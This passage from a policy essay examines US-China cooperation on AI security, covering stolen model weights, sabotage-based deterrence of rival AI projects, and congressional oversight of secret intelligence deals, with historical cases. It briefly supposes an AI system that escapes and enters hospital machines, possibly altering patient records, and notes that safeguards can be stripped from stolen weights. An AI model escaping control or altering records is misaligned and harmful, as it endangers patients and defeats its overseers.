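FireEye could also count only the break-ins it saw, mostly in its customers' networks, so a group that became more careful would look like one that had stopped. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused China of violating its 2015 pledge. Some of the hacking had probably moved from the army to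 the ministry, which is better at hiding it.

The pledge would also cover AI poorly. It concerned hacking, so it did not apply to an employee who carries files out of a building. A more serious problem is that it depended on the thief's purpose. A government that stole a model to strengthen its armed forces would not be breaking the pledge, even though the same weights can be used both to design weapons and to write advertising. A rule based on purpose gave American negotiators what they wanted, which was to protect their companies while keeping their own spies free to work. For AI, such a rule would forbid only the theft that matters least to national security.

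### Russia's arrest of the REvil gang

Governments should find it easier to cooperate against criminals, and Russia once cooperated with the United States in this way. REvil, a Russian-speaking gang, locked victims' computers and demanded payment to release them. In 2021 it extorted $11 million from the meat company JBS and disrupted as many as 1,500 businesses through an attack on the software company Kaseya. After Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva that June, White House and Kremlin officials began discussing such gangs, and the Americans passed on information about individual suspects. On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had detained REvil's members at Washington's request.

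The FSB made the arrests, but political leaders had set up the channel. The timing was also suspicious, because Russian troops were massing around Ukraine and Moscow may have wanted to show Washington what it would lose in a confrontation. Russia invaded six weeks later, and by April a Russian official was complaining that the United States had closed the channel.

Russia did not extradite the suspects; its constitution forbids extraditing citizens. Its prosecutors charged them mainly over stolen payment cards and malicious software rather than the attacks on American companies. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. Four more received five-year sentences in June 2025 but went free because of the time they had already spent in custody.

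Russia had evidently been able to find these men whenever it chose. This suggests that a government can make arrests quickly when its leaders see an advantage, and that help against criminals is among the first forms of cooperation to end when relations collapse. China may have more reason than Russia to act against AI criminals, since its own banks would be exposed, but Beijing could still withhold help as a bargaining chip.

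### Deterring each other with sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of promises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build AI strong enough to dominate it. Each would watch the others' projects and sabotage any that came too close. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state might begin by spying and covertly spoiling a training run, go on to cyberattacks against a data centre or its power supply, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. The three suggest that governments keep the threat stable by making these steps clear in advance and building data centres far from cities.

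The scheme doesn't require trust, but it relies mainly on intelligence services to do a difficult job. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals may not be able to tell when a project is becoming dangerous, because chips and electricity are poor indicators of what a model can do and a breakthrough may come quickly. A government that waits for proof may therefore act too late, but acting on suspicion may wreck a harmless commercial project.

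Nuclear deterrence is less demanding in this respect because a state can wait until it has been attacked before it retaliates. A state that threatens sabotage has to strike first and be right about what it is striking. The state whose data centre fails may also be unsure whether the cause was an attack or a fault, and the attacker may prefer to leave it unsure.

Experts also disagree about how likely a war over AI is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his colleagues at one end of the range and a group led by Burdette at the other. They add that even a large lead in AI would bring lasting dominance only if it also removed the rival's ability to retaliate, which might be technically impossible. They criticise a later article by Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust each other with such power and not considering whether one of them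 could earn that trust.

### Spies inside the laboratory

Patell and Guest examine how the United States, if it had an overwhelming advantage in AI, might persuade China that it would not use that advantage to threaten China's survival. A private assurance from a diplomat would prove very little, because the United States would lose nothing by giving it.

Spending money to prove good intentions may not work either. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a peaceful America. It would be worth 50 to an aggressive America, which would also keep a chance to dominate worth 40. If America destroys something worth 8 to show goodwill, Beijing learns nothing, because both kinds of government would accept that loss. If it destroys something worth 12, only the aggressive kind would accept the loss. Patell and Guest therefore prefer penalties that America would suffer only if it broke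 its word, such as forfeiting assets held by someone else, but in this example the penalty would have to exceed 40.

Beijing might find evidence it gathers itself more convincing than anything Washington offers, much as East German spies could report in 1983 that NATO was only holding an exercise. Patell and Guest write that a rival would need to believe that the AI systems it knows about are harmless to it and that no others exist. A Chinese spy in an American laboratory could help Beijing judge both, since the spy could read test results that nobody had prepared for China to see and might hear about a secret project.

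The spy's report could quickly go out of date, though. Patell and Guest point out that a government's aims may change once it has the power to dominate, and no source inside a laboratory can report on a decision that nobody has made yet. A model's safeguards are also weak evidence, since anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove those safeguards. A spy could correctly report that the model refuses to plan attacks on China, and a modified copy might still plan them.

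The greater danger is that the laboratory finds the intruder. Someone who can examine a model closely enough to judge it can often copy it, and may be able to damage it. An American company that finds Chinese software on the systems storing its weights cannot tell whether the Ministry of State Security wanted to reassure itself about the model, steal it or sabotage it. The company would have to assume the worst, lock down its systems and reveal less about its work, which would leave Beijing more worried.

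Penetration could reassure one side only until the other notices it. Governments that want to reassure each other for longer would do better to agree on access, such as letting testers question a model on its owner's premises without being able to reach the weights. That would require an explicit agreement, and the tests still wouldn't show whether there was a hidden laboratory elsewhere.

### A warning about stolen weights

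Suppose American intelligence learns that a gang has copied the weights of an American model with advanced hacking abilities, is running it on rented machines in Xiamen, China, and plans to rob banks in both countries. Washington could use the planned alert channel for serious AI incidents, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes, or the CIA director could call the Ministry of State Security. Either way, American officials would have to decide how much to tell Beijing.

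| What Washington reveals | What Beijing could do with it | What Washington risks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and abilities | Warn banks and repair weak software | An embarrassing admission, and a description of what the model can do |
| A digital fingerprint of the files | Confirm that a seized file is an exact copy | Very little |
| Test questions to which the model gives distinctive answers | Recognise a copy that the gang has altered | A leak that lets the gang train those answers away |
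| The address of the machines | Find them and arrest whoever is using them | Exposure of the source, and loss of the weights to Beijing |

A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from a file. Identical files produce the same string, and it is safe to share because nobody can rebuild the file from it. But the string changes completely if the gang alters a single weight. The test questions would still identify the model after small changes, though they would require telling more people how to identify it.

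The address is the most useful part of the warning but the hardest to give, because once Chinese police seize the machines, the Chinese government has the weights. Washington could ask it to delete the weights in front of American witnesses, but the police could copy them first. American officials might therefore prefer to withhold the warning and disable the machines themselves, which would mean secretly attacking computers on Chinese soil. If Beijing noticed, it might well mistake the operation for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe.

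Giving Beijing the address would let it obtain the weights, but Washington might reasonably do so anyway if the gang was about to strike, or if the model was old enough that China had little to gain from it. If the machine was in a third country, Washington could give the address to that country's police instead.

Beijing would also have doubts. It could check the fingerprint against the files and search the machines' records, but it could not easily confirm that the gang had stolen the model, since an American service might have planted it to embarrass China or to see how Chinese investigators work. The arrests would probably resolve this doubt better than anything Washington said.

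Even a successful raid would not get the model back. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. To run it, the gang would need roughly the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, a type that Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy, according to TechCentral. The gang could easily move the model, unlike the test site in the Kalahari, which stayed where it was after the Soviet Union reported it. Nor can anyone count the copies of a file the way inspectors can weigh uranium to see whether any is missing. Even if Beijing truthfully reported that it had destroyed every copy it found, Washington would not know whether the gang had sent another one to someone else.

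Both governments would have to assume the model would stay loose. They could tell banks which weaknesses it exploits, exchange signs of its attacks and ask companies that rent out chips to look for customers running it. Little of this would depend on trust, because a bank in Shanghai and a bank in New York can repair the same software without either government knowing who stole the model. Washington also wouldn't have to reveal its source or hand over the weights, so officials could send that part of the warning while still arguing about the address.

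## Accountability: what the legal and historical record shows

American officials who told Beijing where to find a stolen AI model would take a risk on behalf of its owner, the banks it threatened and the public, probably without asking any of them. A book chapter from Brookings (2019) divides accountability into two parts, with a service giving an account of what it did and someone else judging whether it acted properly. In practice, accountability for a private understanding between rivals depends on whom officials must tell, who can object, and who can correct a mistake.

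### What American officials must report

A congressional subcommittee created in 1969 discovered military base and aid agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress every binding international agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty. Presidents could still avoid reporting an arrangement by making it non-binding, and Congress partly closed that gap in December 2022.

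The amended Act (*United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*) requires monthly reports to Congress with the text of each new agreement and its legal authority. The State Department must also publish most agreements within 120 days, but not classified ones. The same duties now apply to a non-binding arrangement if it could significantly affect American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing.

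However, Congress exempted any non-binding arrangement made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or "any element of the intelligence community". The CIA and China's Ministry of State Security could therefore sign a non-binding promise not to steal each other's model weights, and the Act would not require anyone to report it. If the promise were binding, even if only spoken, the CIA would have to consult the secretary of state beforehand and put it in writing, and the State Department would have to report it to Congress, in a classified annex if necessary.

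| Arrangement | Report to Congress under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Binding agreement by any agency, written or spoken | Yes |
| Written non-binding arrangement by diplomats or finance officials | Yes, if it is significant or a committee leader asks |
| Spoken non-binding arrangement by the same officials | Unclear |
| Non-binding arrangement under intelligence or defence authorities | No |
| Tacit coordination | No, since there is no agreement to report |

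The arrangements that Washington and Beijing made in autumn 2026 fall into several of these rows. A written procedure for running the AI incident channel would probably count as significant, since finance and trade officials are in charge of it. The planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries would probably be exempt. The presidents' spoken understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions is harder to classify, and Congress may have no text of it to read. The Act expressly requires officials to write down spoken agreements only when they are binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

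The exemption depends on which legal authority officials use, not on the subject or the other country. The State Department has reported under the Act both a multilateral understanding on military AI and a memorandum signed with Iran in June 2026, so the reporting requirement evidently doesn't rule out deals with adversaries. But if a president sent the CIA director to Beijing to settle similar terms, government lawyers could treat the result as either presidential diplomacy or intelligence work. If they treated it as intelligence work, the foreign affairs committees would have no right under the Act to see it.

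A written request from a committee leader would not help Congress learn about coordination between intelligence services, because the exemption for intelligence and defence in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) applies even to such requests. By contrast, when the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee requested the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States in April 2025, the administration handed over the diplomatic notes the next month.

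The State Department is also often late with the arrangements it must report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 311 arrangements reported between October 2023 and March 2025. According to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), the department reported nearly a third of them late and missed the publication deadline about half the time. The publisher of Lawfare has sued over late and missing texts, and on 31 August 2026 a federal court rejected most of the government's grounds for dismissing the case. A victory could speed up publication, but it would not make public anything that the Act exempts.

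### The intelligence committees

The CIA must still tell the two congressional intelligence committees what it is doing. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities that have not yet begun, but the committees do not have to approve those activities. The Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* limits the duty by allowing "due regard" for the protection of sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters".

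Secrecy News (2011) described a directive that lists what intelligence agencies should normally report to Congress, including activities that the president or the National Security Council has specifically ordered. A CIA channel to Beijing would probably qualify, so a few dozen members of Congress and their staff might know about it. They could question the director in private and cut the CIA's budget. But they could not tell the public about the channel, or ask an outside engineer whether a Chinese promise to delete a model's weights could be trusted.

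The rules are stricter for covert action. If the two services planned to jointly sabotage an AI laboratory in a third country, the president would have to approve the American part in a written finding and normally report it to the committees before it began. In extraordinary circumstances, he could tell only eight congressional leaders. Congress tightened these rules in 1991, after the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and Reagan approved part of the operation retroactively. No comparable procedure applies to a conversation between spy chiefs, although it could commit the country to more than many covert operations do.

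Few of these relationships become public. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* counts hundreds of agreements between American and foreign services, nearly all classified and none legally binding. It lists China and Russia among the adversaries that American services have had such ties with. It also describes a channel between the CIA and North Korean intelligence that carried personal messages between the two countries' leaders, starting in 2009.

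### When a foreign service can keep overseers out

Under the third-party rule, a service may not pass on another service's information without that service's consent. The rule protects sources, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some agreements treat even oversight bodies as third parties.

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched data from an internet hub using search terms, called selectors, that the NSA supplied. In the summer of 2013, the press reported that this joint work had affected European Union offices and people whom the German constitution protects. Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014, and the committee asked for the lists of selectors. After Washington replied that the committee was an outsider, the German government withheld the lists, and two opposition parties went to court.

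The Federal Constitutional Court's *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016) allowed the German government to withhold the lists from the parliamentary committee. The court held that the government could reasonably fear that handing them over without American consent would damage cooperation and leave a gap in German security. It added that the committee had learned a good deal by other means, including how many selectors the BND had rejected. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the committee, complained to DW that much of the BND's illegal conduct would stay hidden. The government's fear was realistic, since Germany relied on American intelligence about terrorism. But the ruling also let a foreign government limit what German legislators could learn about their own service.

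If the CIA accepted the same rule in its dealings with China's Ministry of State Security, Beijing could object to Congress seeing a Chinese account of an AI accident. The CIA could refuse to treat its overseers as outsiders, but the ministry might then share less with it.

Overseers already do not count as third parties in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) went further than the 2016 decision and required Germany to ensure that the third-party rule does not obstruct oversight of the BND's surveillance. But access to files solves only part of the problem. Dutch overseers quoted in *Surveillance by intelligence services* said they often could not find out whether a foreign service had collected its data lawfully. Similarly, an American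 overseer could read what Chinese engineers had told the ministry about an escaped AI system without knowing whether the ministry had threatened the engineers.

### Oversight in Britain and China

British governments must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but this rule doesn't cover non-binding memoranda. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine secret material, but ministers may withhold some of it, and the prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports.

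China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but no Chinese parliamentary committee or court is publicly known to review the Ministry of State Security's dealings with foreign services. The ministry is formally part of the government but in practice answers to the Communist Party, whose National Security Commission Xi Jinping chairs. A 2017 law requires intelligence agencies to supervise their own staff and gives citizens a right to report abuses, but creates no independent body to investigate them.

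Communist Party discipline inspectors work inside China's Ministry of State Security. One of them, Liu Yanping, received a suspended death sentence for bribery in 2023. The party can therefore punish officials, including its own inspectors, but the inspectors protect the leadership's interests. A Chinese spy chief who made a bad bargain with the CIA might have to answer to Xi, but the public would probably never hear of it.

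### The missile trade of 1962

The private settlement of the Cuban missile crisis would have failed all three tests. On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States could remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in four or five months. According to Dobrynin's cable, which the National Security Archive reproduces, Kennedy said the president could say nothing publicly because an announcement would "seriously tear apart NATO". When Khrushchev tried to confirm the arrangement in a letter, Kennedy handed it back. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he said such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career.

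Nine people, including the president, attended the meeting that approved the message. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that as far as he knew none of them had told anyone else. Turkey, the other NATO members and Congress had no chance to object. Kennedy misled all three of his living predecessors about how the crisis had ended. He also secretly edited a magazine article that popularised the story that the Soviets had simply "blinked". The article accused Adlai Stevenson, Kennedy's ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich" by favouring a missile trade.

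Other officials then spread the false account, probably without knowing it was false. The State Department told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid "fallacious comparison" between the removal of the Jupiters and that of the Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir revealed in 1969 that he had discussed the Jupiters with Dobrynin, but denied a bargain. His editor, Theodore Sorensen, had cut a passage that described one. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein found evidence of a hedged promise in newly opened files. Bundy confirmed the secret assurance in 1988, and Sorensen admitted making the cuts at a conference in Moscow the next year.

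Bundy conceded that the secrecy had misled allies and later officials into thinking that firmness alone had been enough. It is harder to show what harm this did. Lyndon Johnson, who was vice-president in 1962, was not at the meeting, and as president he took the country deeper into the Vietnam War. But Bundy, Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, who were among his chief advisers on Vietnam, had been there. They knew about the trade and still recommended escalation, so the false lesson can only partly explain the escalation.

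Kennedy had good reason to keep the bargain secret that weekend. Making it public might have divided NATO and strengthened the Americans who wanted to bomb Cuba, and Khrushchev accepted the need for discretion. But the last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, and after that, secrecy protected reputations more than the settlement. Kennedy's aides could at least have told his successor the truth without making it public.

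### Kissinger's two sets of talks

The Soviet Union knew about Henry Kissinger's private negotiations while his own side's experts did not. Gerard Smith led the American delegation at the talks on limiting strategic weapons, opposite Vladimir Semenov. Disagreements within the American government had leaked to the press. Nixon and Kissinger negotiated privately with Dobrynin to break a deadlock and avoid the usual review by several departments, without telling senior national security officials, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*.

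In May 1971 Semenov began accepting terms that Smith had never heard of, because Kissinger had offered them to Dobrynin. On 11 May Kissinger complained to Dobrynin by telephone that "apparently our channel is not working properly" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Moscow had told Semenov about the private talks, and Semenov then tried to get a better deal from Smith (Arms Control Wonk, *Gerard C. Smith*). Smith could have conceded something that Kissinger had already refused.

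Smith's delegation included the people who understood the weapons. Kissinger had told Dobrynin that he did not much mind whether a missile freeze covered submarines, which left a difficult question open. The two governments were still arguing over how to count older submarines when the talks ended in May 1972. Smith sent the White House some conditions but warned that he found it hard to turn them into a formula that anyone could explain logically. He wrote that this was the best he could suggest in the short time he had.

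Nixon also tried to use the private line for his own political benefit. Records published by the National Security Archive show that he tried, unsuccessfully, to discourage Soviet leaders from meeting Senator Edmund Muskie, who hoped to run against him for president. Smith's delegation would have had no reason to pass on such a request, and might have leaked it.

*At the Summit, Achieving Détente* credits the private talks with producing the Moscow summit of May 1972, where the two leaders signed the arms agreements. But Kissinger could have hidden the talks from the press and still told Smith about them. If the CIA director discussed model theft with the Ministry of State Security while finance officials negotiated the incident channel, Beijing could similarly press whichever set of officials knew less. An engineer who knew about both negotiations would also be more likely to notice that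 the two sets of officials meant different things by "theft".

### Libya's weapons and Libya's dissidents

Libya's disarmament is the strongest example in favour of letting intelligence services negotiate, but it also led to some of the worst abuses. In March 2003 Musa Kusa took an offer on Libya's weapons to MI6 after the CIA had dismissed it. Mark Allen of MI6 and Stephen Kappes of the CIA led the talks that followed. That October Western governments stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made Libya's nuclear programme much harder to deny. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft began removing equipment the next month, and international inspectors checked what remained.

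Secrecy probably helped the talks. If they had leaked, Qaddafi might have pulled out to avoid looking as if he was surrendering weeks after the invasion of Iraq. But Libya's resulting commitment was public and inspectors could verify it, so other governments did not have to take the word of MI6 or the CIA.

The relationship continued, however. In March 2004 the CIA flew Abdel Hakim Belhaj, the leader of an armed group opposed to Qaddafi, from Bangkok to Tripoli along with his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar. MI6 had told Libya where to find them, and Allen wrote to Kusa that delivering Belhaj was "the least we could do". Libya imprisoned Boudchar for about four months and Belhaj for six years, and he said his jailers tortured him. Later in March 2004 another dissident, Sami al-Saadi, was put on a flight from Hong Kong to Tripoli with his wife and four children.

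The renditions came after Libya's announcement, so they can't have been needed to obtain it. But Libya was still handing over equipment, and British officials wanted to keep Kusa's goodwill. Officers who had spent months winning his trust were badly placed to refuse him a favour, or to ask what would happen to the people they sent him.

British oversight did not discover any of this. In 2007 the Intelligence and Security Committee reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in such operations. Allen's letter came to light only because rebels captured Tripoli in 2011 and Human Rights Watch found it among Kusa's papers. Britain paid the al-Saadi family £2.2 million in 2012 without admitting liability. In 2016 prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. In May 2018 the government apologised to Belhaj and Boudchar and paid her £500,000. The following month the committee said it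 had ended a wider inquiry into detainees early because the government would not let it question the officers involved.

The Ministry of State Security might want favours too. Suppose an engineer at the Chinese laboratory in the hospital case secretly sends the laboratory's records to an American newspaper and flees to Thailand. The ministry, which has just given the CIA the same records, asks the agency for help finding her. A CIA officer who wanted the next warning quickly would have a strong reason to agree.

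### Remedies, and who holds the facts about AI

None of these cases shows that officials should publish everything. Early exposure could have wrecked the settlement over Cuba or the Libyan talks, and a leak about a stolen model could prompt its thieves to move it. American voters also seem to accept secrecy more readily when it protects a negotiation or operation than when it spares leaders criticism. But officials can easily give the first reason when their motive is the second, and outsiders can't tell which it is.

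Delayed disclosure helps most when a secret has a natural end. A law could require officials to review a private arrangement after, say, two years and publish it unless they could name a continuing danger. Under such a law, Americans might have learned about the Jupiters in the mid-1960s. The same law would have been too slow to help Belhaj and Boudchar, who needed someone to object before the flight.

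Closed briefings can work if officials give them before making a promise. Congress could also narrow the exemption in the Case-Zablocki Act so that the foreign affairs committees receive significant intelligence arrangements in a classified annex. This would add a few dozen people who might leak, which is a serious risk when a source's life is at stake. But the committees would need to see only the terms of an arrangement, not the name of the spy who made it possible, and they would know more than the intelligence committees about what diplomats had already promised.

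An inspector general works inside an agency, reports to both its head and Congress, and can read the files instead of relying on a briefing. The CIA's director can block an investigation on national security grounds, but must explain why to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, told Congress that a whistleblower had made an urgent complaint. It turned out to be about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's leader, and it led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. Congress had learned about a private conversation with a foreign leader, but the dismissal gave the next inspector general reason to be more cautious.

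All of these remedies apply to governments, but companies hold much of the important information about an AI incident. An inspector general could establish what the CIA told Beijing about an American model that had escaped, but would find it harder to learn why it escaped. The model's developer would have its own reasons to favour a quiet settlement, since publicity could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. If officials relied on the developer's advice about what was too sensitive to publish, they might protect the company's interests while believing they were protecting national security.

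Air accident investigators are better placed because they can take the flight recorders without the airline's permission, and they publish the causes of a crash so that other airlines can avoid a similar one. An equivalent body for AI could secure a developer's logs within hours and examine them in private. It could then publish the technical causes without revealing how American intelligence had traced the attack or what the two spy chiefs had said to each other.

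In the hospital case, Washington might have good reason to withhold the Chinese company's name for a week while the two services worked to stop the attack. The hospitals would still need to know at once which machines the AI system had entered and whether it had altered any records. Otherwise a doctor relying on an altered record could give a patient the wrong dose, and disclosure when the archives open would come too late to prevent it.
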